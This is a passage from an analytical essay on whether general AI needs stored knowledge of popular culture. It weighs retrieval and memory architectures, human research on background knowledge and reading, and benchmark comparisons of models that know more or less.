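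The two sides may differ more in tone than in substance. Karpathy wants a basic curriculum and Mowshowitz a minimum viable knowledge base, so both would leave some facts out. They disagree about how much a model loses when a fact is left out, which depends on how well retrieval works.

### The four steps of a lookup

To use a fact it hasn't stored, a model has to do four things. It has to notice that something is missing, turn the gap into a query, choose a source from the results, and use what it finds in the task. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that the whole lookup works is

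*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

If each of the four steps in a lookup succeeds 95% of the time, the whole lookup succeeds about 81% of the time. But if the model notices only 30% of the gaps in its knowledge, it can't fill more than 30% of them by looking facts up, however good the search engine is.

Consider two sentences from a travel diary, and a model that reasons well but knows no films:

- "The motel looked like the one in *Psycho*, so I decided not to shower."
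- "The young man at the motel desk kept mentioning his mother, so I decided not to shower."

The first sentence contains a title that the model doesn't recognize, which shows what to look up. A query such as "Psycho motel shower" is easy to form. Almost any source will explain that in Alfred Hitchcock's film a young motel owner, who seems to live with his mother, murders a guest in the shower, and the model can then use this to explain the joke.

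The second sentence makes the same joke without naming anything. Its words are all ordinary, and it can be read literally, perhaps as saying that the conversation went on so long that the writer was too tired to shower. If the model stops at that reading, it won't run a search, even though searching for a motel clerk, a mother and a shower would very likely lead to *Psycho*. A person who knows the film doesn't have to decide to search, because the sentence reminds them of it.

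Good reasoning can help with the first step. The word "so" might make a careful reader suspect a reference, because a clerk's remarks about his mother are a strange reason not to wash. Many allusions give no such clue. If the diary had said only "Nice motel. I skipped the shower", a reader who knew the film might notice the allusion, but even they couldn't be sure that the writer meant it.

Checking every sentence for allusions can produce many false alarms because allusions are rare. As a made-up example, suppose that one sentence in 500 contains an allusion, and that a checking program catches 95% of allusions but wrongly flags 2% of ordinary sentences. In 10,000 sentences, the program would catch 19 of the 20 allusions and raise about 200 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. The model would then have to judge each flag, and it would be tiresome to use if it often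 mistook ordinary remarks, such as complaints about a hotel bathroom, for references to Hitchcock.

Even a model that notices it lacks information may not look it up. In phil111's thread about the small Liquid model, whose makers recommend it for using tools, one user had it write a joke to a file, then said that the file had changed and asked how many times it now contained the word "cat". The model reasoned that it needed to read the file, but then asked the user to paste in the contents. It used its tools only after the user told it which ones to try. The user had already replaced a faulty settings file that interfered with tool use, and reported that the model still sometimes needed extra prompting to call a tool. This is one exchange with one small model, but it suggests that a model with search will not necessarily use it.

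### Results on direct questions

A user who asks a direct question has already done the first step of identifying what to look up. Retrieval has worked best on such questions.

An early study, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023), compared how well models answered questions about popular and obscure subjects. It introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on facts such as who directed a film, and used Wikipedia page views to measure each subject's popularity. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects. Giving a model a retrieved passage helped most with obscure subjects. On popular ones it could make answers worse, because models sometimes followed a misleading passage when they would have answered correctly without it. The researchers got better results by retrieving passages only for obscure subjects.

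That finding gives some support to both sides of the Hugging Face dispute. The facts that phil111 cares about are by definition popular, so they are the ones a model can most easily store and gains least from looking up. But the models date from 2022 or earlier and usually received a single passage that they couldn't check or replace. A modern agent can read several pages and search again.

Later results on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, were much more favourable to search. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90% of the questions correctly, and a version of the smaller GPT-4o mini 88%. In OpenAI's earlier tests without search, the two models had scored about 38% and 9%. Search cut the gap between them from 29 percentage points to two. Both models are long out of date, and the questions suit search because each has one short answer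 that someone had already found online. Even so, the results strongly suggest that a system does not need to store a fact in order to state it.

For recent facts, such as the *Shogun* awards that CED6688 asked about, retrieval isn't even in competition with storage.

Memes are harder to look up, even though anyone who asks a model to explain one has already pointed out that there is something to explain. Web search helped only a little in the study by Wang and colleagues. Notes written by people helped more in the study by Dipto and colleagues, though the two studies used different memes and scoring. A person who writes a note has already recognized the character, found the right episode and picked out the relevant fact. A model that sees an unfamiliar cartoon face may not have any words to search for, so the search can fail even when the need for one is obvious.

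### Memory that needs no decision to search

Some newer designs avoid the first step, in which the model decides whether it needs a fact. The system automatically retrieves something from a memory separate from the main network as each piece of text comes in.

The separation happens during training. If the separate memory has supplied a singer's name, the prediction is right and the training procedure has little to adjust. The main network can then learn things that the memory can't supply.

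Researchers at Apple gave a small model a memory bank of 4.6 billion extra parameters, divided into blocks, in *Pretraining with Hierarchical Memories* (Pouransari and colleagues, 2025). The system added whichever blocks suited the text. A model with 160 million parameters, using 18 million more from the bank at a time, performed about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size. Rare facts ended up mostly in the bank, and common knowledge in the small model.

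In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek gave a language model a memory called Engram, a very large table that the model consults using the last two or three tokens it has read. The model scored 3.4 points higher on the MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, than a model without the table that had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computing. It gained more, 5 points, on a set of reasoning problems called BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers' explanation is that, with the table, the network's early layers no longer have to reconstruct familiar phrases.

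This is good evidence for part of Karpathy's view, that memorizing takes up capacity a model could use for thinking. It doesn't support discarding the knowledge, since the system kept its facts and got better at reasoning because they were stored in an easily accessed table. Engram also resembles the compact database that phil111 proposed, although its table consists of learned parameters rather than a readable list of singers and albums.

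A related method had a more dramatic result in the NanoGPT Speedrun, a hobby competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text in the shortest time. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints retrieved using short runs of consecutive tokens. The improvement was larger than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. It shows that much of predicting text is routine enough for a lookup to handle. But the contest measures only prediction, so training six times faster doesn't mean the model reasons better or knows more.

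Automatic memory can still fetch the wrong thing. A table that responds to two or three consecutive tokens could retrieve facts about *Psycho* from "Norman Bates", the name of its motel owner, but the diary's second sentence contains no phrase that distinctive. A system like Apple's, which chooses blocks based on the whole text, is more likely to connect motels, mothers and showers. Both teams report gains on standard benchmarks, which are not designed to test allusions.

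With Altman's enormous context, a model would also not have to decide whether to search. A language model compares each new token with the text already in its context, so if the screenplay of *Psycho* were there, the model could in principle connect it with the diary without sending a query. It might still fail to pick out one scene from a trillion tokens.

### Stories, and the cost of searching

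Fiction is the hardest case for retrieval, because a writer often doesn't know what to look up until the story needs it. phil111 complained that a model which fetches facts about a show before writing will force them into the plot. Someone who has watched *Friends* for years mostly uses their knowledge of the show without stating it. They know what Joey would never say, and how long Ross can talk before somebody interrupts him. A list of facts about the characters contains little of this, and a model that has fetched one may use the facts just because it has them.

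Retrieving better material might help. A program could fetch whole scripts and tell the model to study how the characters talk, and long context windows make this practical. The study by Chakrabarty and colleagues gives a reason for doubt, because training a model on an author's books worked much better than putting 20 sample passages in its context. However, the comparison was uneven, because the training used an author's complete works while the prompts included only a small part of them. The models in the study are also old.

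Some weaknesses in comic writing don't come from missing facts. Karpathy complained on the No Priors podcast that when he asks a leading model for a joke, he still gets the same one as years ago, about scientists not trusting atoms because they make everything up. These models were trained on thousands of other jokes. A search engine could supply thousands more, but a model that picks the most predictable joke from memory would presumably do the same with search results.

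phil111 also argues that running a small model at home makes little sense if it needs the internet for its basic functions. Anyone with a connection could instead use a large online model such as DeepSeek's, which is cheap and far more capable. Without a connection, on a camping trip for example, the small model couldn't look up the facts it lacks.

A database stored on the same machine would still work on a camping trip with no internet connection. Delay is a harder problem. A researcher can wait ten seconds for a fact, but a radio host bantering with a caller can't, and neither can an interpreter at a live comedy show. In those jobs, "good enough" has to include speed. An automatic memory could be quick enough, but a web search might not be.

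Another user in the thread suggested skipping retrieval and training the Liquid model further on about 100 million tokens of text about popular culture, which would put the knowledge back into its parameters. The user expected this to be easy. If it is, the dispute over small models matters less, since anyone who needed a culturally informed version could make one. But it may be harder than the user expected, given Karpathy's remark about damage to other abilities.

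### Which jobs retrieval covers

Whether a system needs to store facts depends on the job. An editor checking cast lists and release dates, or a journalist checking who won an award, has direct questions that retrieval answers well, so a system doing this work doesn't need to remember the answers. An employer would have little reason to care that Hendrycks and colleagues would call this reliance on retrieval a capability contortion.

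It is less certain that looking facts up is enough for subtitling. A translator who misses an allusion to *Psycho* will produce a sentence that is correct but not funny, and because nothing looks wrong, nothing will prompt the translator or the software to check. A comedy writer, by contrast, has to think of the allusion in the first place. Both seem to need knowledge that comes to mind without a query. That knowledge could be in the model's parameters, in a separate memory that the model always consults, or perhaps in a very long context. If the last two work, the step is false as it stands, because the knowledge must be immediately available but needn't be in the main network.

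A fairly inexpensive experiment could test this. Researchers would write pairs of sentences like the two about the motel, give them to a model with little stored knowledge of popular culture and a good search engine, and count how often it searches and how often it interprets the joke correctly. Adding ordinary sentences about motels would show how often it reports a reference where there is none. A good score on the unnamed allusions would remove the best remaining reason for thinking that an AGI has to store knowledge of popular culture itself.

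## What studies of people show about general knowledge and ability

The transfer argument, that learning about culture improves other abilities, would matter even for a system that could look up every fact. Studies of people are relevant because most ideas of general intelligence are modelled on people. These studies strongly support a narrower claim, that knowing about a subject makes it easier to read about that subject. There is much less evidence that cultural knowledge improves anything else.

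### What writers leave out

E. D. Hirsch, an American professor of English, made the best-known case for shared knowledge in his 1987 book *Cultural Literacy*. An extract in *The Essential Elements of Literacy* (Hirsch, 1987) describes an experiment on conversation. A researcher in Harvard Square, carrying a local newspaper, asked passers-by how to get to Central Square. They replied in a few words, such as "First stop on the subway." The next day he said he was from out of town, and people told him how to buy a token, which train to take and what sign to look for.

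Writers have to guess what their readers know, and they leave out whatever they expect everyone to know already. Hirsch concluded that reading isn't a skill that works equally well on any text. The 17- and 18-year-olds he tested in Richmond, Virginia, could read every word of an essay comparing the Civil War generals Grant and Lee but still miss the point, because they didn't know who the two men were.

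Readers often don't notice themselves using such knowledge. In *Rediscovering Knowledge as the Key to Reading* (Education Next, 2026), Hirsch and the psychologist Daniel Willingham give an example from a reading test for fourth-graders. A mouse stares at light through stained-glass windows and holds a handkerchief over his heart. The story doesn't mention that the windows are beautiful, so a child who doesn't know that such windows move people can follow both actions and miss the connection. In both this story and the joke about the motel clerk's mother, nothing in the text shows the reader that something is missing.

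*Assessing E. D. Hirsch Jr. and Cultural Literacy* (Shepherd, 2019) reports that Hirsch studied what American lawyers knew, as a sample of educated people, and used the results to draw up a list. Hirsch wanted schools to teach traditional knowledge, not popular culture, and called much of television "the intellectual equivalent of junk food". But his argument applies to anything that writers assume their readers know, and many writers assume some knowledge of television.

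The argument also requires less detailed knowledge than phil111's quizzes. Hirsch points out that British readers enjoyed *1066 and All That*, a comic history of England, without remembering what Ethelred the Unready was unready for. By this standard, a reader should know that *Friends* is a sitcom about young people in New York, but doesn't need to know the full cast.

### The baseball experiment

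The best-known test of this idea used baseball, a part of American popular culture. In *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, Recht and Leslie (1988) gave a baseball quiz to all 624 seventh- and eighth-graders at a school in Wisconsin. Teachers read the questions aloud so that poor readers wouldn't be at a disadvantage. The researchers then chose 64 pupils, 16 for each combination of high or low baseball knowledge and high or low reading comprehension. High meant above the 70th percentile, and low meant below the 30th.

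Each pupil silently read a 625-word account of half an inning between the Milwaukee Brewers and the Detroit Tigers. After each of its five parts, the pupil acted out the play with wooden figures on a model field and then retold it. The researchers counted how many of the text's 197 ideas the pupil mentioned.

| Group | Ideas retold (of 197) | Correct moves (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Good readers who knew baseball | 131.5 | 31.4 |
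| Poor readers who knew baseball | 113.8 | 27.5 |
| Good readers who knew little baseball | 68.4 | 18.8 |
| Poor readers who knew little baseball | 48.4 | 13.9 |

The poor readers who knew baseball retold about two-thirds more of what they read than the good readers who didn't. They also closed much of the gap with good readers who knew the game.

Recht and Leslie also concluded that good readers who knew little about baseball did no better than poor readers who knew little about it. They based this on a statistical test that combined all their measures and showed no significant effect of reading ability. But on average, good readers retold about 19 more ideas than poor readers, while readers who knew a lot about baseball retold 64 more than those who knew little. Judging by the published averages and spread, the difference between good and poor readers would have been significant if retelling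 had been the only measure. Reading ability probably mattered, though much less than knowledge.

The two groups of pupils also differed in other ways. Of the 32 who knew baseball, 22 were boys, compared with 10 of the 32 who didn't, and those who knew baseball may have cared more about the story. The bigger problem for the transfer argument is that the experiment tested only whether knowing about baseball helps people read about baseball, not whether it helps them read about an unrelated subject, such as volcanoes, or solve puzzles. The studies of football, spiders and photocopiers that Education Next mentions have the same limit.

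### Teaching knowledge in schools

A better test of transfer would be to teach children many subjects for years and then examine them on texts they had not been prepared for. Core Knowledge schools, which follow a curriculum Hirsch developed, come close to this. They teach a detailed sequence of topics from kindergarten to eighth grade, including Greek mythology and the solar system.

Grissmer, White and colleagues, in *A Kindergarten Lottery Evaluation of Core Knowledge Charter Schools*, studied nine of these schools in Colorado that were oversubscribed and chose pupils by lottery. Because the choice was random, winners and losers should have been similar at the start. Winning a place raised reading scores in grades three to six by 0.24 standard deviations, and attending raised them by 0.47. The second figure is about twice the first because only about half of the winners enrolled, and the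 calculation assumes that winning did not affect those who went elsewhere.

Hirsch and Willingham put the gain at about 16 percentile points, which they consider far larger and longer-lasting than the gains from most reading programmes. Neither is neutral, since Hirsch founded the organisation behind the curriculum and Willingham co-wrote the study.

The result also depends heavily on a statistical correction. Arnold Ventures' *Long-Term Follow Up of a Randomized Controlled Trial*, a summary by one of the study's funders, reports the analysis that the researchers registered in advance. The effect on the main outcome, sixth-grade reading, was 0.04 and not statistically significant. The effects in fourth and fifth grade were 0.09 and 0.12, and only the fifth-grade effect was significant. The much larger figures come from a new method for removing two sources of bias that the researchers say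 nobody had noticed before. They may be right, but other researchers should test the method before anyone relies on the larger effects.

The Hechinger Report's *Inside the latest reading study that everyone is talking about* raises other doubts. The schools may have differed from others in teacher training or character education, and the study can't separate their effects from the curriculum's. The claim that the schools closed the gap between rich and poor children rests on 16 pupils at one school. The whole advantage had appeared by third grade and didn't grow afterwards, although one would expect the benefits of knowledge to accumulate.

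Teaching people about a subject tends to produce smaller gains on tests that come closer to measuring transfer. In *Content Knowledge and Comprehension*, Kim and Cao (2025) combined 55 studies of such teaching. It raised knowledge of the subjects taught by 1.36 standard deviations and reading comprehension by 0.44, but scores on standardized reading tests by only 0.21. Comprehension improved much more when teachers prompted pupils to use what they already knew (0.66) than when teachers built new knowledge (0.19).

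The timing of learning may also matter. Learning and the Brain's *The Complex Relationship between Knowledge and Reading* describes a study in which pupils benefited from learning about a topic immediately before reading about it, but not from lessons a month or more earlier. It may sometimes be enough for people to get facts just before they need them, roughly as a model does through retrieval.

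### Whether knowledgeable people reason better

People who know more also tend to reason better, but the connection is modest. *The predictors of general knowledge* cites a finding that fluid intelligence predicted about 10% of the variation in general knowledge scores, or a correlation of about 0.3. Crystallized intelligence predicted up to 30%, but this result is partly circular because crystallized intelligence is usually defined to include general knowledge.

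Few studies compare knowledge of popular culture with knowledge of academic subjects. For *Measuring Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2023), Rusche and Ziegler quizzed 1,450 Germans, including 415 members of Mensa, a society for people with an IQ of at least 130. Mensa members scored 1.14 standard deviations higher in science than the other participants, so the average member knew more science than roughly 87% of them. In the category that included television, sport and modern music, their lead was only 0.43 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant.

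Reasoning may still be related to knowledge of popular culture. The lead in history, politics, economics and religion was smaller, at 0.35, but it was significant, so the 0.43 may be an imprecise measurement of a real difference. The category also included classical literature, art, geography and medicine. People who could name Coldplay's singer tended to know more about art too, but only slightly more about science.

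Results may also vary between countries and subjects. American undergraduates with larger vocabularies and more general knowledge tend to know more about recent entertainment news. Knowledge of sport depends more on interest than on ability.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that learning about culture makes people cleverer. Able people may simply learn more from the same television, books and conversations, as in Cattell's investment theory, in which people use fluid intelligence to acquire knowledge. Knowledge and ability could also be correlated without either causing the other, if parents who buy many books also help with mathematics homework.

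The study *Bright people know more about wine* tested 525 people on grape varieties, regions and production methods. IQ correlated at 0.31 with wine knowledge, and still predicted it after the researchers allowed for work in the wine trade and drinking habits. Few people would conclude from this that memorizing French wine regions improves reasoning. The 0.31 may overstate the role of reasoning, because the IQ test included some vocabulary and general knowledge. Wine knowledge correlated at only 0.14 with scores on a puzzle test based on shapes.

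Ability probably doesn't explain everything. Education Next cites an experiment in which high-school students' broad knowledge correlated at 0.68 with their reading scores, even after the researchers controlled for IQ. But reading tests use texts that assume knowledge, so the result supports Hirsch's point about reading more than it supports a general effect on reasoning.

### Knowledge at work

If general knowledge improved people's other abilities, one might expect it to make them better at their jobs. A 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which *Bright people know more about wine* cites, found an average correlation of 0.51 between intelligence test scores and job performance. That figure now looks too high. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected their data, and they estimated the correlation at 0.31.

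Sackett and colleagues found a somewhat higher correlation, 0.40, for tests of job knowledge. Such a test might ask an electrician about wiring regulations, but not about pop songs. Intelligence probably predicts performance partly because able people are quicker to learn what their jobs require.

For a music supervisor, though, knowing pop songs is job knowledge. These findings fit the view that cultural work needs cultural knowledge, but they give no reason to think that knowing songs helps electricians. Testing that would require a study of electricians who reason equally well and know their trade equally well but differ in how much popular culture they know, and such studies are hard to find.

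### People from other societies and centuries

People can be generally intelligent without knowing today's popular culture. Isaac Newton clearly was, although he lived before films, pop songs and video games. Countless people alive today are too, although they know nothing about American television. Shepherd, for example, describes an Amazonian tribe whose members share knowledge of the uses of hundreds of plants.

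This is a strong objection to any definition that requires an AGI to know particular songs and films, but a weaker one to the economic argument. Newton would have been bad at writing for a late-night comedy show, at least in his first few months, and that could reasonably count against him under a definition based on today's work.

A defender of cultural knowledge can reply that Newton knew a culture different from ours. He knew the Bible, and his readers could take a good deal of shared knowledge for granted. Hirsch also stresses that the knowledge people need differs between countries. He describes an experiment in which similar groups of Indian and American readers read two letters, one about an Indian wedding and one about an American wedding. Each group read the letter about a wedding from its own country faster and understood it better. Perhaps every general intelligence needs some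 shared culture, but not any particular one.

This reply is plausible, but intelligence may not require a culture even though all intelligent people have one. People who can learn and who live among others will pick up a culture whether or not it helps them reason. Raising a child without one to test this would be unethical, and known cases of extreme isolation also involve neglect and a lack of language.

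The reply's requirement is also much weaker than phil111's. A model trained only on books printed before 1900 would have a shared culture, because it would know Dickens, the Bible and plenty of old jokes, but it would fail every question about *Friends*.

### What carries over to language models

Hirsch's point about reading also applies well to models, because it concerns the text as much as the reader. If a writer leaves something out, a model has to get it from somewhere, just as a person does. In the meme study by Dipto and colleagues, notes on the cultural background helped every model, which is much like the result of the baseball experiment. Neither result requires the knowledge to be in the reader's long-term memory.

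The link between knowledge and ability is less likely to carry over to AI models in the same form. It arises in people partly because abler people learn more from similar surroundings, whereas a model's knowledge depends heavily on which texts its developer chose and how many parameters it has. A model that can't name a single singer has probably had unusual training data, just as an adult who can't has probably had an unusual life, and the gap is weak evidence of how well either one reasons. Knowledge and reasoning may still improve together across models, for instance because larger models tend to be better at both.

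The school studies are also a poor guide to what a model would gain from films and songs. The lessons mostly covered subjects such as science and history, and the children already knew a great deal about how people behave from living among them. A language model has to learn this largely from text, so stories and gossip might teach it things that a child learns at home. Researchers can test this more directly in models than in people, by training two copies of a model on different texts and comparing what they can do.

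## Comparisons of models that know more and less

Models differ greatly in how much they know, so comparing them is an easy way to look for ability without knowledge. At least one small model is excellent at competition mathematics although it recalls hardly any obscure facts. This is good evidence that some reasoning doesn't need a large store of facts. It is weaker evidence about popular culture, because the standard tests of knowledge barely cover the films and songs that most people know.

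### What SimpleQA measures

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that shouldn't change over time. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), one person wrote each question and its answer, another answered it independently, and the question stayed in only if the two answers matched. The researchers estimate that about 3% of the questions are still faulty.

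The questions also had to be hard. The question writer saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one model got it wrong. This rule removes most common knowledge. Few fans could answer the surviving questions that ask for the exact day on which Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified gold, or which American station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. A model with a low score lacks obscure facts like these but may still know more familiar ones, such as the cast of *Friends*.

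Science and technology is the largest subject in Wei and colleagues' question set, with 858 questions, followed by politics with 709 and art with 550. Television, films, games and sport also appear, and the fan site Fandom is a source for nearly a tenth of the questions. But Wei and colleagues published no scores by subject, so their results can't show whether a model answers questions about television less accurately than questions about politics.

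The original selection of questions was also rather odd, and Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that 119 were about when Colombian towns were founded. They removed near-duplicates, corrected answers and rebalanced the subjects to produce the 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. Without search, GPT-5 answered 50.9% of these correctly, GPT-5 Mini 17.3% and GPT-5 Nano 10.2%. With tools, models scored almost perfectly.

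A low score can also reflect caution. Claude Opus 4 answered only 19.2% correctly, but it attempted only 35.5% of the questions. When it did answer, it was right 54.1% of the time, about as often as GPT-5. For this reason SimpleQA results often include an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly (*a*) with the share of attempted questions answered correctly (*b*):

F = 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

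For Claude Opus 4 this is 28.3%. Neither the F-score nor the plain percentage shows how many more answers the model would have got right if it had guessed.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to phil111's concerns because its 2,104 questions are on subjects that interest many users, including sport. Cheng and colleagues checked that Wikipedia contains the answers. They then picked the less common subjects and discarded questions that models answered easily, so this test also leaves out the best-known facts.

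Strong models scored very differently on it. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% correctly from memory, GPT-5 55.8%, Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6% and GPT-5 mini 16.0%. Claude 4.5 Opus was Anthropic's best model at the time, so a leading model could evidently recall less than half as much as a rival. Caution may again explain some of the difference. The four models scored much closer together, between 67.9% and 83.8%, on a separate set of questions that allowed search.

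### A test built around paid work

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues chose these areas partly because together they account for 44% of US wages, and avoided "trivia style" knowledge (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and they were meant to test facts that only an expert would know.

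The main score rewards a model for admitting ignorance. If *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *N* the total number of questions, the score is

100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ *N*

A model that gets half the questions right and half wrong scores 0, as does one that declines to answer them all. In November 2025, GPT-5 had the joint highest accuracy, at 39%. But it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, which works out to a score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, at 36%, but the highest score, at 4.8, because it guessed less.

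The best models have improved greatly since then. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. This October 2026 revision dropped questions that most models had come to answer correctly.

In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 in business; and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. For the revised test, Artificial Analysis publishes a colour-coded chart that compares models within each subject. Neither version of the test has a separate score for film, music or games.

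AA-Omniscience is therefore almost useless for measuring knowledge of popular culture, but its design is relevant to the economic argument. Jackson and colleagues set out to test the knowledge that matters in important industries, and they did not include entertainment among their six areas. They chose to leave it out and did not find that it was unimportant, and more than half of US wages fall outside the six areas.

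They do offer one argument for stored knowledge, that a model needs some of it to search well. A model that doesn't recognize an acronym may not know what to look for. The unnamed allusion to *Psycho* poses a similar problem, except that an unfamiliar acronym at least shows that something is missing.

### gpt-oss-20b

The clearest case of strong reasoning with little knowledge is gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the results below. Both models were set to reason at length and had no access to search. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard science questions on which people with relevant doctorates score about 65%.

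| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 6.7% | 16.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 85.3% | 90.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 60.7% | 62.4% |
| Tau-Bench Retail (customer service) | 54.8% | 67.8% |

The larger model answered two and a half times as many SimpleQA questions correctly, but the two models were almost equal at mathematics and at fixing software. They differed more in science and customer service. So the disadvantage of a smaller model with fewer facts depends heavily on the task, though the table doesn't separate the effect of missing facts from other effects of size.

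A model that knows less may still do well at mathematics because it can work towards a solution step by step, whereas it can't work out who sang a song that way. When OpenAI raised the reasoning setting of the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, from low to high, its score on AIME rose from 37.1% to 91.7%, while its score on the MMLU rose only from 80.4% to 85.3%. The model wrote more than 20,000 tokens on average for each AIME problem.

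The model also guessed when it should have declined. It gave wrong answers to 91.4% of the SimpleQA questions and left only about 2% unanswered. A model that knows little doesn't have to guess this often. In the tests by Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku was right on only 16% of questions, about as few as gpt-oss-120b, but it gave wrong answers to just 26% of the questions it didn't get right. A model like Claude 4.5 Haiku is a better candidate for the cognitive core that Karpathy wants, because a model that can't detect gaps in its knowledge is less likely to search for what it lacks.

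Users also noticed that gpt-oss knew very little. A commenter on *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a review by Zvi Mowshowitz, wrote that the model has only the narrow knowledge and skill needed to match OpenAI's o4-mini on the usual benchmarks, and is much worse at almost everything else. If that is right, its high scores overstate how useful it is, and missing knowledge is only one of its weaknesses.

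gpt-oss-20b is no longer a strong model overall. Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many benchmarks into one capability score, ranks it 147th of 248 models on its page for *gpt-oss-20b*, although it was 32nd of 133 when it came out. It shows that a system can do competition mathematics without knowing many facts. It doesn't show that a system can do most jobs that way, since it failed nearly half of the simulated customer-service tasks.

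### Qwen, Phi and a small model from Liquid

phil111's comparison of two Qwen models has one advantage over most comparisons, because both models came from Alibaba and had 72 billion parameters. A difference in size can't explain the difference in knowledge. The weakness is the test, which phil111 wrote, runs and scores privately.

Qwen2 scored 73.9 on the original version of the test, and Qwen2.5 scored about 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 77.9 with 70 billion parameters and between 62 and 65 with 8 billion. After phil111 made parts of the test easier, Qwen2 scored 85.9 and Qwen2.5 scored 68.4, which narrowed the gap between them from about 24 points to 17.5. The gap is still large, but the change shows how much the result depends on one person's choice of questions.

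The published SimpleQA results described above don't include either Qwen model, so they can't confirm the drop. The best support comes from other people in the same thread. One praised Qwen2.5's translations but agreed that it had less world knowledge, and CED6688, who defended the model, had also noticed the drop. It is reasonable to believe that Qwen2.5 knew less about popular culture than Qwen2, even without trusting the exact numbers.

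Whether Qwen2.5 reasoned better in return is disputed. It scored higher on academic tests, but phil111 thought it still made nearly as many obvious mistakes in mathematics and logic and had become somewhat worse at recalling science. When asked about a Thorne–Żytkow object, a hypothetical kind of star, the model called it a "thorne-żytowski star". If phil111 is right about science, Qwen2.5 isn't a clean example of a model that lost knowledge of popular culture and kept everything else.

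Microsoft's Phi 3 fits the same pattern on phil111's private test. phil111 grouped it with Yi and InternLM, two other families whose models led Hugging Face's benchmark rankings for their size. Their versions with about 8 billion parameters scored only 35 to 40 on popular culture, compared with at least 62 for Llama and Gemma models of similar size. They could still list the casts of *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory* without a mistake, so they aren't evidence of what a system with no knowledge of popular culture could do.

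The small Liquid model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, is a more extreme case. According to phil111, it got the main characters of some of the world's most-watched shows wrong and didn't recognize the British sitcom *Black Books* as a real show. Liquid trained it on 38 trillion tokens, so these errors weren't due to a lack of training text.

phil111's comparison with older models of similar size is less fair than it sounds. The Liquid model has 8 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for each token, and another user objected to comparing it with models that use all of theirs. phil111 gave examples of its errors but no score. phil111 also considered it too unreliable for mathematics, coding or tool use, and two other users had trouble getting it to use tools. If they are right, it is a model that is both ignorant and weak, which tells against neither side.

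### Writing and reasoning at OpenAI

Altman admitted that OpenAI neglected writing while it worked on reasoning and code, and the result was worse writing than the older GPT-4.5's. This might suggest the same trade-off in much larger models. It at least shows that a company can improve its models at some kinds of work while they get worse at another, and that users notice.

But writing well is different from knowing about popular culture, and OpenAI's emphasis on reasoning doesn't seem to have made its models more ignorant in general. In the tests by Haas and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 50.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 34.4% for GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering. That comparison didn't include GPT-4.5. Altman also described neglect rather than an unavoidable trade-off, so his remarks don't support the idea that a model has to give up one ability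 to gain the other.

### One general ability or several

If models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything, a highly capable model that knows little would be unusual. Researchers can measure this tendency with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying quantities, or factors, that account for most of the variation in a set of test scores.

Suppose that 20 models take four tests. If the same models do well on every test, one number per model is enough to predict nearly all the scores, and a single factor explains most of the variance. If a model's score in mathematics gives no clue to its score in coding, no single number works well. When every pair among *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share of variance that the main factor explains is

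(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) ÷ *K*

The main factor explains 25% of the variance in scores on four unrelated tests, and 92.5% if the four tests all correlate at 0.9. In studies of people, it usually explains 40% to 60%.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarizes the largest such study of models, a 2024 paper by Ilić and Gignac. They analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that one factor explained about 66% of the variance. They called this factor achievement rather than intelligence because it resembled crystallized ability more than fluid ability. On their reading, models differed mainly in how much they had learned.

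Krakauer's own data cover far fewer models but show how the pattern changed. For eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, one factor explained 92% of the variance in scores on the MMLU, two sets of mathematics problems and a coding test. It explained 80% for seven models from the next six months, and 64% for the models that followed, when companies began training them to reason at length.

The 64% comes from only four models. Three factors can perfectly reproduce any set of scores from four models, so a pattern is easy to find in such a small sample. Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't confirm a second factor. When he analysed all the models together, adding each new one to the earlier ones, the main factor still explained over 90%.

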